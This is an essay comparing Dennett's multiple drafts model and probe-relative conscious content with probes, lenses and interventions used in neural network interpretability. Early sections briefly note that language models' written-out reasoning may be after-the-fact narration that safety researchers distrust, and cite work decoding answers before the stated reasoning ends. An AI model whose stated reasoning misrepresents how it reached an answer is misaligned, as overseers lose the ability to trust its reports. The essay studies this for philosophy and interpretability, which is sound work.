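# Probe-Relativity of Content in Dennett's Multiple Drafts Model and in Neural Network Interpretability

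## What Dennett and interpretability researchers each mean by a probe

Content is probe-relative when what a brain or a machine appears to represent depends on how, when and where someone looks. Content means what an internal state is about, such as a light being green or a noun being plural. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the idea of probe-relativity its best-known form in 1991. He held that the brain keeps many versions of what is happening, and that which version counts as a person's experience depends on when and how somebody draws a response from that person. He called whatever draws the response a probe.

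Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks, also uses probes. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote.) Interpretability researchers find that the content they decode from a network depends on where and how they read it, which resembles Dennett's view. But the shared word seems to be a coincidence, and the two kinds of probe differ greatly. Dennett's probe makes the system itself respond. Somebody asks a question, and the person whose experience is at issue answers. The usual probe in interpretability is a second, much smaller program that reads a copy of the network's internal numbers without affecting how the network runs.

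Few people have compared the two literatures in print. One exception, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), discusses the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. It suggests that if Dennett and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga are even roughly right, human conscious experience consists partly of the same after-the-fact narration that safety researchers distrust in models. Comparing Dennett's probes with what researchers read from inside a network goes a step further, but it does not require that the network be conscious. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, takes its framework from theories of conscious access in humans, yet stays neutral on whether a model has subjective experience.

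### The multiple drafts model

René Descartes thought that messages from the senses met in the pineal gland, where an immaterial mind became aware of them. Scientists have mostly dropped the immaterial mind, but Dennett (1993), in *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, accused many of them of keeping the idea of a central meeting place in the brain. On this view, a person becomes conscious of something when and only when the signals about it reach that place. Dennett called the place the Cartesian Theater and denied that it exists.

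Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) sets out the replacement. When a dog walks into view, parts of the visual system register, at different moments and in different places, that something has appeared, where it is, what shape it has, then its colour, its motion, and eventually that it is a dog. Dennett calls each of these events a content-fixation. Once a specialised part of the brain has registered a feature, the result doesn't have to go to a central judge to be examined again. It can directly help other parts of the brain register something else, make the person press a button or smile, or leave the person readier for a while to see animals or to read the word "bark" as a noise rather than the outside of a tree.

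Later events can also revise a content. Over some hundreds of milliseconds the brain adds to what it has registered, merges it and overwrites it, in no fixed order. For example, this editing makes the visible world look steady, even though the eyes jump about five times a second and the image on the retina jumps with them. Most contents have some small effect and fade, and a few last long enough to shape what the person later says. So at any moment the brain holds several fragments of a story, fixed in different places and at different stages of editing. Dennett calls these fragments drafts. The brain may still revise any of them, and none is the official version.

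In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne considered two signals, A and B, where A reaches one part of the brain before B does, and B reaches another part before A. If signals became conscious on arriving at one of those places, the order of arrival there would determine the order in which the person experienced them. They argued that no place in the brain has that role.

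*Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne's (1992) reply to critics, adds a historical parallel. British and American negotiators signed a truce on 24 December 1814. The news reached officials of the British Empire on different days, and in January British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans without having heard it. The Empire learned of the truce some time between late December and the middle of January. There is no more precise answer, because the Empire was nothing more than its officials and institutions. Anyone who wants an exact date has to choose an official arbitrarily.

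In the Multiple Drafts model, every content-fixation has a definite place and time in the brain, and a good enough instrument could in principle record them all. Dennett denies that the complete record would mark a moment when some content became conscious.

Dennett later decided that the metaphor of drafts was too weak to replace the image of a theatre. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), he preferred to speak of fame in the brain. On this account, a content is conscious to the extent that it gains influence over what the brain does next. His example is Jim, a first-time novelist who is due to appear on a magazine cover and on television, until an earthquake takes over the news. Jim does not become famous, because fame consists in what happens afterwards, and the expected attention never comes. Dennett thinks it likewise makes no sense to suppose that a content was conscious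 for a few milliseconds but had none of the usual after-effects.

### Drawing a response from a person

Dennett uses the word "probe" for anything that draws a report or other response from a person at some moment. Examples include an experimenter's question, a required button press, and a question people ask themselves, such as whether a light just flickered.

When a probe prompts someone to report a stretch of experience, the result is a narrative, which is one version of that experience with its events in some order. The brain may have registered the events in a different order, just as a sentence can mention events in a different order from the one in which they happened.

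The result of a probe depends on its timing. By the next morning, a person may have no narrative left, or only one they have revised. For example, people tend to remember saying what they ought to have said at a party. A very early probe can show how quickly the brain registered a feature, but it changes how the stream would otherwise have developed. Dennett concludes that no single moment is right for all purposes.

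Dennett holds that "there are no fixed facts about the stream of consciousness independent of particular probes." On this view, there is no true original version of the experience for a late probe to distort. A cautious psychologist could accept everything up to this claim and still think that badly timed probes distort an experience that took place anyway. Dennett's main argument for going further starts from an illusion in which a coloured light seems to move.

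### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two transformers that anyone can download. The dimensions of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, are a useful example.

A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens. At each token's position in the text, the model keeps a list of 2,880 numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. At first, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each of 36 layers in turn uses the list's current numbers to calculate what to add to them. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information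 from earlier positions, and then a second step works on each position separately.

Suppose the text is "She rowed to the bank". In the first layers, the numbers at the last position encode the word "bank" and not much else. In later layers, they can also reflect the rowing, and so the fact that "bank" here means a riverbank. After the last layer, the model multiplies the numbers at the last position by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for each of the 201,088 tokens. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process for the next position.

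An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In a model of this size, a text of 1,000 tokens (a page or two) produces 36,000 activations, which contain more than 100 million numbers in total. Researchers can save every number and reproduce them all, apart from rounding, by running the same text again, and nobody can do anything like this with a brain.

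Much of this resembles the brain as Dennett describes it, with contents spread over many places, in various stages of completion, and no inner viewer. The likeness is weaker for revision. Dennett's drafts overwrite one another, but in a transformer that writes text, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so later words can't alter the activations at earlier positions. If the sentence continues "She rowed to the bank and asked for a loan", the activations at "bank" stay the same, and any change of interpretation has to appear in the activations added at later positions.

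### Reading an activation, forcing an answer, intervening

The numbers in an activation carry no labels, so researchers need some means of turning them into content. One is the trained probe, a small classifier that a researcher fits to a network's activations to predict some property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced trained probes for networks that sort images into categories.

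A researcher might, for example, test whether layer 12 carries information about whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher runs several thousand sentences through the network, saves the layer-12 activation for each one, and labels each sentence by hand. The classifier then learns to predict the label from the activation. In the simplest version, it computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *W* and *b* are numbers adjusted during training, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the classifier also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, then layer 12 carries the information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

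Training a probe does not change the network's own weights. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. The comparison extends a little further than they took it. Like a thermometer, a trained probe has a scale, which the researcher sets by choosing the labels. A probe trained to tell singular from plural will classify any activation as one or the other, even where grammatical number is irrelevant.

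The label can also be something the network has not done yet. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four-option questions to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the model's final choice using only that layer's activations up to some point in the reasoning.

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary, without hand-made labels. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's output step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly an activation like this one tends to push the model towards producing them, either immediately or later in the text, on average over a thousand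 sample texts. The vocabulary limits the possible readings, so a concept that takes several tokens to spell out has no entry of its own in the basic version of the list.

A forced answer, by contrast, comes from the model itself, when its reasoning is cut short and it is made to reply at once. Boppana and colleagues cut off a chain of thought at a certain point, added a prompt for the final choice, and read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D. The model does some further computing before it replies and can draw on the activations of every layer, whereas each trained probe has access to only one layer. For comparison, they used another language model to check whether the same partial text already indicated an answer, which is what a person could learn from reading it.

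The forced answer is the closest of these methods to a probe in Dennett's sense, because someone interrupts the system, demands a reply, and gets it from the system itself. But a person has only one stream, which an early question permanently diverts. Researchers force an answer from a model on a copy of the text, so the original chain of thought is unchanged.

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an activation to see how it affects the model's later behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations* describes one such procedure. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The researcher measures how far an activation points in the directions of two chosen words, swaps the two amounts, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Other interventions remove a direction altogether. Interventions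 test whether the model uses what a researcher has decoded from an activation, which no reading can establish. Suppose a lens gives "river" for the activation at "bank". If swapping "river" for "money" leads the model to continue the story with a loan, that is good evidence that the model was using what the lens picked up.

### Three grades of relativity

That different probes yield different contents is common ground between the two fields. By itself the observation settles very little, since it can hold for three quite different reasons. (The names for them are neither Dennett's nor the interpretability researchers'.)

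The mildest form of probe-relativity is relativity of access, in which different probes reveal different facts that were all there before the probing. For example, an X-ray shows that a patient has a broken rib, and a blood test shows that the same patient is short of iron. The patient's condition doesn't depend on which test the doctor chooses. Each test reveals part of it, and a doctor who orders enough tests can put the parts together.

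In relativity by disturbance, the probe changes the content or helps to produce it. Suppose a parent opens the bedroom door to check whether a baby is asleep, and the creaking hinge wakes the baby. The parent correctly finds that the baby is awake, but opening the door made that true. There was already a fact about whether the baby was asleep before the door opened, and the parent would have discovered it if the hinge had been silent.

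Constitutive relativity is a different kind of claim. It holds that there is no fact, independent of any probe, about which content is the content of experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare this to an author who circulates a paper by e-mail and keeps revising it as comments come in. Most of the readers who matter see an early draft, and the published version is archived and affects nobody. What those readers say the author argued will depend on which draft they read. Each draft exists and has a date and a definite wording, but no fact determines which one is *the* paper, so anyone who wants an answer has to choose one.

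Dennett grants that probes can disturb experience, as his warning about early questions shows, but he also makes the stronger, constitutive claim that there are no fixed facts about experience independent of a probe. Most measurement problems come from limited access or disturbance, and they can be remedied, at least in principle, by taking more readings, using a gentler instrument, or working on a copy. If Dennett is right about experience, a better instrument would not help, because there is no probe-independent answer for it to find.

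The three can look the same to the person using the probe, who sees only that two readings disagree. Knowing how the probe works narrows down the possible reasons. Trained probes and lenses don't alter the network's run, so disturbance cannot explain why two of them give different contents for the same activation. Disturbance can explain a disagreement when the researcher forces an answer, because the model keeps computing between the cut and the reply, and the demand for an answer may help produce the content the researcher hoped to find.

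## Colour phi: two histories of one illusion that no test can separate

When two small spots light up in quick succession a short distance apart, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. Psychologists call this the phi phenomenon. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the two spots had different colours. The motion might disappear, leaving two separate flashes, or the spot might gradually change from one colour to the other as it moved.

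Kolers and Michael von Grünau published their results in 1976. In the version Dennett made famous, a red spot lights up, then a green one beside it. *The Logic of Appearance* says each flash lasts about 150 milliseconds (ms), with a gap of about 50 ms between them, so green starts some 200 ms after red. People report seeing one spot that starts out red and abruptly turns green about halfway across. They report this even on the first trial, before they could have learned to expect green. Kolers also had them set a pointer, as soon as they could after the flashes, to the place where the colour seemed to change.

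People see the spot turn green before it arrives. But the brain has no information that the second spot is green until it has processed light from that spot, so it must produce the colour change after the second flash, even though people experience the change as coming earlier. Psychologists call such effects postdictive, because a later event alters how a person perceives an earlier one. One such effect in touch is the "cutaneous rabbit". A device taps someone's arm, for example five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. The person feels evenly spaced hops up the arm, starting with the second tap. But if the later taps never come, the person feels all five taps at the wrist.

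### Editing before experience or after it

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways colour phi could arise, and name them after two ways of falsifying history. Stalin's officials staged show trials, which reporters could describe accurately even though the confessions were false. In George Orwell's *1984*, the Ministry of Truth rewrites the archives after the event.

On the Stalinesque history, the brain edits the sequence before the person experiences it, much as a broadcaster delays a live programme by a few seconds to cut swearing. The brain holds back the red spot until the green one has come in, then inserts a moving spot that changes colour between them. The person has one experience, which contains an illusion, and remembers it correctly.

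On the Orwellian history, the person experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, with no motion. A fraction of a second later, before the person can report anything, the brain replaces the memory of those two experiences with a memory of a moving spot, so the person sincerely describes motion they never experienced.

Over longer periods the distinction causes no trouble. Suppose a surgeon implants a memory, so that on Monday you recall a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, though no such woman was there. Everyone would agree that you first experienced her on Monday. Dennett and Kinsbourne then shorten the interval. A long-haired woman without glasses jogs past, and a minute later you say she wore glasses, because you remember another woman who did. That older memory may have contaminated your memory of the jogger about a second after she passed, which would be Orwellian,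 or it may have affected your vision as she passed, so that you saw glasses from the start. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that your brain had probably registered the long hair before it wrongly added the glasses, but they deny that this settles whether you ever experienced a jogger without glasses.

### The button-press test

The Stalinesque history seems easy to test. If the brain has to wait for the green spot before it can finish editing, people can't experience the red spot until at least 200 ms after it appears. So an experimenter could tell people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne gave no data from such a test, but they expected people to press about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed.

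Deliberate responses come nearly as fast as the body allows, which is evidence against the idea that experience always lags by 200 ms, with or without a green spot. After we subtract the time signals take to travel in and out and the time needed to prepare the movement, little time remains for such a delay. The press must therefore start before the brain has registered green. That appears to support the Orwellian history, on which the person experienced red, began to press, experienced green, and then had the memory of both experiences replaced by a revised one.

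A defender of the Stalinesque history can reply that the press was unconscious. The instruction to respond to red had prepared some process in the brain to detect red and start the finger moving before the edited experience occurred. On this account, the person describes the moving spot accurately and is mistaken only if they insist that they saw red before pressing.

The button press shows when the brain had detected red well enough to move a finger. It dates the experience of red only if people must be conscious of something before they can deliberately respond to it, which the two sides dispute. A more precise response wouldn't help. The commentator Wasserman suggested that Kolers's pointer avoided the problem, because people used it to match a position instead of describing what they saw. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that leaving a knob in a chosen position is still a statement, though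 a more exact one than people could make in words.

The person who sees the illusion can't tell the two histories apart either, since both leave them with the same memory and the same conviction. The two sides can agree on which events happen in the brain, where and when the false content enters, and everything the person says and does. They differ only over whether that content enters before or after the experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is "only a verbal difference" between the two positions.

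They draw the same conclusion about metacontrast. In one example, a disc flashes, followed by a ring that fits closely around where the disc was, and people report seeing only the ring. Yet when made to guess whether there were two stimuli, they do much better than chance. Perhaps the disc influenced their guesses without their ever being conscious of it, or perhaps they saw it and forgot it almost at once.

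Dennett and Kinsbourne's own account of colour phi has no inserted frames. Different parts of the brain register the red, the green and the motion, and together these lead to the conclusion that a red spot moved and turned green. Nobody inside is watching, so the brain need not depict the stages in between. In reply to the psychologist Roger Shepard, they admitted overstating this point, because some brain processes do pass through intermediate states of an illusory movement. But they maintained that such a process can itself be the brain's judgement that something moved, with no later viewing required.

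Better brain recordings would not distinguish between the two histories either. Suppose activity in MT, a region of the cortex that responds to motion, is the event in which the brain concludes that the spot moved. Timing this activity to the millisecond would not show whether it revised an experience the person had already had or helped to prepare one.

### When to ask

A button press at the first sign of red and a description given a second later yield different contents for the same trial. Dennett holds that neither time is right for every purpose, since early questions disturb the stream and late ones draw on revised memories. Dennett and Kinsbourne add that no time in between is optimal, because perception passes gradually into memory, with no boundary to mark such a time.

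A dispute between the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and the philosopher Patricia Churchland shows what happens when people assume there is a right moment. Libet argued that the cortex must be active for up to about 500 ms before a person consciously feels a touch on the skin, although the person experiences the touch as having come earlier. Part of his evidence was that stimulating the cortex directly after a pulse on the skin could change the sensation people reported from that pulse. This sometimes worked more than 500 ms after the pulse, but in most cases it had no effect after 200 ms. He gave people a few seconds after each trial to make their report.

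Churchland instead asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they were conscious of a touch like the ones Libet had used. They took 358 ms on average. Producing a word takes time, so she concluded that they had become conscious of the touch within about 200 ms.

Libet answered that people can start to say "go", just as they can start to tap a finger, before they are conscious of what they are responding to. This is the Stalinesque reply to the button-press test. He trusted unhurried reports more because they gave people a chance to examine their evidence, but a few seconds is also ample time for an Orwellian revision. Libet thought relying on short-term memory was no problem for people whose memory was sound. As Dennett and Kinsbourne point out, this begs the question, because the Orwellian hypothesis is that even sound memories are revised this way.

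Both probes seem reasonable for what they measure. Churchland's shows how soon a touch can control speech. Libet's shows what people believe about the touch a few seconds later, and how long that belief remains open to change. The two results conflict only if there was a particular moment at which the touch became conscious, which both of them took for granted. Libet himself admitted that no known method could establish the absolute time of an experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne think this is because there is no such time. (They did not rest much on Libet's data, which came from very few subjects under inadequate controls and which nobody had replicated.)

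The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod and colleagues found that people start to react to a stimulus at different times depending on whether they respond by hand or by voice. One interpretation is that the hand responds before awareness and the voice after it. Dennett and Kinsbourne suspected that the difference came from the tasks, because redirecting a hand that is about to move is easier than producing an arbitrary word. In their view, nobody can find out whether the spoken response came before or after awareness, because "there is nothing to know."

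But Dennett and Kinsbourne don't always treat probes so evenly. They write that subjects in colour phi were conscious of a moving, colour-changing spot, because that is what the subjects say and believe. They advise asking subjects whether they were also conscious of a stationary red spot a moment earlier. Subjects will say no, which is also the answer on the Stalinesque history. Yet elsewhere in the paper they count button presses among the ways people communicate their experience. If someone presses a button to signal "red" and then describes a moving spot, one trial has produced two reports, and the Multiple Drafts model seems to give no reason for preferring the second.

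### From "we cannot tell" to "there is no fact"

Several commentators, among them Lycan, Van Gulick, and Glymour and colleagues, accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has no factual content if no possible observation could bear on it. Few philosophers now accept this doctrine, because there can be a fact of the matter even if nobody can discover it. For example, there was a definite number of fish in the North Sea at noon on 1 January 1700, although nobody counted them and nobody ever will.

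If the argument were only that no test can separate the two histories, it would fail, because one of them could be true even if we could never find out which. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal where the debate took place, held roughly this view. He thought that conscious events have real times that introspection can't confirm, and that the problem was therefore one of method. In that case, the relativity in colour phi would be relativity of access to a single fact that no probe can reveal.

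Some of Dennett and Kinsbourne's wording invites the accusation. They stress that both histories can account for any data we could ever collect, and they call the gap between them "a difference that makes no difference." Their reply to critics contains a better argument, which starts from what a conscious person consists of. They compare a person to the British Empire at the time of the truce of 1814. Someone with enough boats and nets could have counted the fish, but there was no exact date on which the Empire learned of the truce, because the Empire was nothing beyond its officials and institutions. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that people are likewise nothing beyond the processes in their nervous systems. Once we have dated every process that registered red, green or motion, no further fact remains about when the person became conscious of red.

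Dennett and Kinsbourne (1994), in *Counting Consciousnesses*, illustrate the point with three horses galloping round a track. One leads and then another, until they all slow down and go back to the stable. Someone who hears about this asks which horse won. None did, because there was no finish line, and one can say so without being a verificationist.

The horses show that someone can deny a fact for ordinary reasons. They don't show that the brain has no finish line, which an opponent will say is the point in dispute. So the argument depends on whether some event in the brain could serve as a finish line. In their 1992 reply, Dennett and Kinsbourne call whatever distinguishes conscious events from the rest "property K". They agree that there must be such a property, and propose that a content becomes conscious when it joins the activity that is temporarily dominant in the cortex.

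Dominance comes in degrees, and Dennett and Kinsbourne see no principled way to say how strong it must be, or how long it must last, for consciousness. Suppose that in metacontrast the disc's content is part of the dominant activity for 40 ms before the ring displaces it. No fact about the brain favours either 30 ms or 50 ms as the threshold for consciousness, but if it is 30 ms, the person saw the disc and forgot it, as in the Orwellian history, and if it is 50 ms, the person never saw the disc, as in the Stalinesque history.

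Another commentator, Clark, objected that scientists might yet discover a property with a sharp onset that every conscious content must have, and that these onsets would put experiences in an absolute order. Dennett and Kinsbourne asked what would justify treating such a property as the mark of consciousness. Someone would have to explain why an abrupt difference between neural events matters, and the only evidence is what people say and do, which fits both histories. They also denied that there is any property to find beyond those that bind features together and affect memory, speech and other behaviour.

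They considered even a simple thought, that of a pink elephant, which Harnad had offered as an experience with an obvious onset. The brain has to put its parts together, and different regions may produce "pink" and "elephant" at slightly different times. If each part can acquire property K separately, one can ask whether "pink" became conscious before or after it joined "elephant", which again gives two possible histories.

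This answer to Clark seems too hasty. Researchers could look for property K in easy cases, where several seconds separate seeing something from forgetting it and nobody disagrees about which is which. If one abrupt change in the brain accompanied consciousness in all of those cases, and there was a good explanation of why, it would be reasonable to rely on it at 200 ms as well. Physicists did something similar when they extended the temperature scale far beyond what anyone can judge by touch. One history of colour phi would then be right. But several changes might occur together in the easy cases and separately only within the few hundred milliseconds in dispute. Researchers would then have to choose among them, and the easy cases would give them no basis for choosing.

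The philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic objection, that some of the brain's representations are phenomenally conscious (there is something it is like to have them) and that this isn't just a matter of what people judge. Dennett and Kinsbourne responded that nobody could pick out those representations without relying on people's judgements. Their response depends on what we can find out, so the charge of verificationism retains some force here. It has much less force against their argument with critics who already agree that experience is just distributed brain processes and what those processes do.

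Even if the argument works, its conclusion is limited in two ways. First, the missing facts concern only a few hundred milliseconds. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that there are earlier times when someone is not yet conscious of a thing and later times when they no longer are.

The other limit matters more for probe-relativity. There is no exact date on which the Empire learned of the truce, but it doesn't follow that asking an official would create one. To get from "there is no fact" to "the facts depend on the probe", Dennett needs the further idea that a report, or a question people put to themselves, settles what they experienced. He defends this idea as first-person operationalism.

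### A small network that shows the illusion

Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, showed that colour phi can arise without the delay, editor or rewritten memory it seems to require. They used echo state networks, in which simulated neurons feed into one another through fixed random connections, so that past inputs leave traces in the network's present state. Training changes only the final readout layer, which calculates each output as a weighted sum of the neurons' activity.

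Each network had 200 neurons and six inputs, one for red and one for blue at each of three positions: left, middle and right. It had five outputs, three for position and two for colour. Keuninckx and Cleeremans fitted the readout to indicate the position and colour of a single stimulus, and to produce no output when several inputs were on at once. They excluded from training any stimulus that jumped from one side to the other and changed colour.

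They then tested such jumps, from red on the left to blue on the right, with shorter and shorter gaps. In some networks, when the gap was short enough, the outputs for "middle" and "blue" briefly rose above the threshold of 0.5 before the output for "right" did. The readout indicated a blue spot in the middle, where there had been no stimulus, before it indicated the spot on the right. Of 100,000 randomly assembled networks, 1,867 did this. Keuninckx and Cleeremans compared these networks with the others on features such as the speed of the neurons and the balance of excitatory and inhibitory connections, and found no clear difference. Their explanation is that colour and position take different routes through the network, so the new colour can reach the readout before the new position does.

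The experiment removes one reason to find the illusion mysterious, because it shows that features that belong together can become separated in time simply because a network processes them at different speeds. But fewer than 2 per cent of the networks showed the effect, so the experiment demonstrates a possible mechanism and gives little reason to think that human brains use it. Keuninckx and Cleeremans conclude that colour phi may have nothing in particular to do with consciousness, and they say that their network has no bearing on conscious perception.

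They do disagree with Dennett on one point. They argue that if perception is physical, there must be activity somewhere in the brain that corresponds to what the person perceives, and they liken the readout layer to the Cartesian Theater. But the network has a finish line because they chose the readout as the place that counted and 0.5 as the threshold. A different threshold could change which output crosses first. The readout is in effect a trained probe, since they fitted it to the network's activity and it leaves the network unchanged. They resist this description because, they argue, the network's calculations never come together in an active representation without the readout, whereas Dennett claims that nothing in the brain has to come together in one place.

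The network also differs from a person in that its outputs classify what is happening now and never include a later report of the trial. An Orwellian revision would have no such report to change, so the network cannot help anyone choose between rewriting a memory and editing an experience.

### Recent experiments on postdiction

Later work on people describes in more detail what the brain does before a postdictive report. *Causal inference shapes crossmodal postdiction in multisensory integration* (2026) models a version of the rabbit illusion that uses flashes and beeps. In the model, people combine what they see and hear if the whole sequence suggests a common cause, so the last flash and beep can alter what they perceive in the middle of the sequence. This explains why later events can affect the perception of earlier ones, but leaves open whether people experienced the middle differently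 before the last pair arrived.

Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, looked for the stages themselves. They showed 18 people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines spreading outwards to either side, all within about 270 ms. In some trials, the lower half of one line was shifted slightly to the left or right. People saw the shift all along the stream, although every other line was straight. When two lines had opposite shifts, people could not report them separately, and their answers about the direction were no better than guesses.

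Electrodes on the scalp nevertheless picked up both shifts. Menétrey and colleagues trained classifiers on the recordings, much as interpretability researchers train probes on activations. The classifiers could detect a single shift about 200 ms after the shifted line appeared. They could also determine, mainly from activity at the back of the head, whether the second of two opposite shifts had come 100 or 200 ms into the sequence. Another pattern, centred further forward over the parietal cortex, distinguished trials in which people reported a single shift correctly from those in which they reported it incorrectly. It did so from roughly 460 to 570 ms after the sequence began, depending on where the shift was.

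Menétrey and colleagues interpret the early pattern as unconscious processing and the change to the later one as the shift towards a conscious percept. This is a Stalinesque history with measured stages. They call the early stage unconscious because people cannot report the separate shifts. But people gave those reports after the sequence had ended, and they would have reported the same thing if they had experienced each shift and immediately forgotten it.

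Interfering with the brain partway through does not separate the two histories either. Menétrey and colleagues describe earlier work in which people saw a shifted line for 30 ms, then a line shifted the opposite way for another 30 ms, and perceived a single line. A magnetic pulse to the brain could change which shift dominated as late as 360 ms after the first line appeared. The experience may not have happened by then, or the memory of it may still have been open to revision. *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion* (2025) used weak electrical stimulation to alter how people detect a visual illusion related to the rabbit illusion, and its result allows the same two readings. So do experiments in which a cue lets people recognise a masked word after its sensory trace has gone, as in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026).

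Either of the two patterns that Menétrey and colleagues found could be proposed as Clark's property K, and they differ at exactly the timescale in dispute. If consciousness accompanies the early pattern, people briefly experience the separate shifts, and if it accompanies the later one, they never do. Menétrey and colleagues grant that nobody can infer the exact time of conscious perception from either pattern, and that the later one may reflect decisions people make after perceiving. They recommend experiments in which people perceive the lines without having to report anything. Such experiments could show how much of the later pattern comes from the task of reporting, but someone would still have to explain why the remaining activity, and not the earlier activity, was the experience.

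## The striking clock: experience before anyone asks about it

In colour phi, a later flash changes what people say they saw. Dennett's case of the striking clock involves no illusion. Someone absorbed in a book notices that a clock is striking only when it reaches, say, the fourth stroke, and can then count back over the three before it. (In *Consciousness Explained*, the person notices after four or five.)

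The listener seems to have heard the first three strokes when they sounded, because it is hard to see how anyone could clearly remember hearing a sound they had never been conscious of. But the listener was aware only of the book until the fourth stroke, so the earlier strokes also seem to have gone unheard.

Dennett pairs the clock with a driver who has been deep in thought or conversation and remembers nothing of the last few minutes of road. Many theorists, including Dennett by his own admission, had treated such cases as unconscious perception guiding intelligent action. In *Consciousness Explained* he changed his mind and called the drive "rolling consciousness with swift memory loss," because if a passenger had asked about a car that had just gone by, the driver could probably have given a few sketchy details.

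So the driver could have answered a question at the time but can't afterwards, while the listener can later answer a question about sounds that went unnoticed when they occurred.

### From the clock to "no fixed facts"

Dennett thinks the puzzle about the clock arises only if experience is a stage that a sound must pass through on its way into memory. His model has no such stage. The brain registers each stroke once, and a trace lasts for a while. When the fourth stroke catches the listener's attention, she wonders how many there have been. This question is a probe, even though it comes from the listener herself. Answering it draws on the traces and produces a narrative in which a clock has struck four times.

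A different probe would have had a different result. If a friend had asked at the second stroke, "What can you hear?", the listener would probably have said "a clock" and started counting, so the question would have changed what came next. Dennett answers the puzzle by claiming that there are no fixed facts about the stream of consciousness independent of particular probes.

The case doesn't establish the claim by itself, because someone can accept everything about traces and questions and still hold that the listener either did or did not hear the second stroke when it sounded. The argument from colour phi is of limited help, because it concerned only a few hundred milliseconds. A clock may take a second or more over each stroke, so the first is several seconds old by the time the listener notices the fourth. What the listener would have told the friend doesn't settle the matter either,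 since the friend's question might have drawn the listener's attention to the sound.

A reader of *Multiple Drafts* (2004), a blog post that summarises Dennett's theory, raised a similar objection, asking whether the argument showed only that we can't tell what someone is conscious of without a probe. The author replied that on Dennett's theory, consciousness requires a single narrative, and only a probe produces one. The author conceded that there might still be some hidden fact about what the person is conscious of, but said we are justified in accepting that there is none if our best scientific theory implies this.

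This defence is better than an appeal to what observers can find out, because it rests on a claim about what consciousness is. But someone who rejects that claim, and thinks a person can hear a sound without forming any narrative about it, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

### Leaving a mark

Operationalists in physics held that a quantity such as length is just the results of a procedure for measuring it. Dennett calls his own view first-person operationalism. He holds that consciousness has no reality apart from the effects that contents have on a person's later actions and, through them, on memory. He also denies that someone could be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they were. In *Get Real*, his reply to a collection of critical essays, Dennett (1994) gives a blunter rule: "if the subject can't report it, it isn't part of the subject's consciousness."

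These three tests give different results for the second stroke at the moment it sounds. The stroke passes the test of effects, because it will affect what the listener later says. It fails the test of belief, because the listener does not yet believe that a clock is striking. It probably passes the test of reportability, since the listener could have mentioned it if asked. Dennett could treat these differing results as evidence for his view. If consciousness is a loose family of effects that normally occur together, there need be no fact about whether the listener is conscious of the stroke when only some of those effects are present. But then the blunt rule about reports is too simple, because it treats one of the effects as decisive.

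In 1969 Dennett distinguished the awareness people have of contents that reach the brain's speech centre from the awareness involved in any suitable response to the world, which he was willing to ascribe to ants and even to electric-eye door-openers. On that scheme, the driver was aware of the road only in the second sense. Dennett later gave up the distinction because he came to think there was no sharp boundary between the two. His main evidence was an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel, who had people respond to the same stimulus in several redundant ways. Normally all of a person's responses agree about how things seem to that person. Under extreme conditions they can conflict, and Dennett argues that we then have no grounds for assuming that some of them have an extra property that makes them the conscious ones.

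### Fame that arrives late

The 2001 version of the theory, fame in the brain, still emphasizes effects but gives the questioner a smaller role. Dennett asks anyone who identifies consciousness with some event in the brain, "And then what happens?" If nothing follows, calling the event conscious explains nothing. If the usual effects follow, he thinks they are all there is to explain.

The clock fits this version well. When an earthquake deprives the novelist Jim of his week of publicity, Dennett allows that Jim may still become famous next month for what he did earlier. Similarly, the first three strokes have almost no influence until the fourth, when they help the listener recognize that it is four o'clock and put down the book. On this account, they become conscious late, as sounds that came earlier.

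The driver fits less well. In 1991 Dennett relied on what the driver would have said to a passenger, but in 2001 he insists that fame takes more than a disposition, since Jim had everything he needed to become famous and still wasn't. No passenger asked about the road, so either the driver was not conscious of the passing cars, or their influence on steering and braking was enough for fame. Language models are also disposed to report things if interrupted, even when no one interrupts them.

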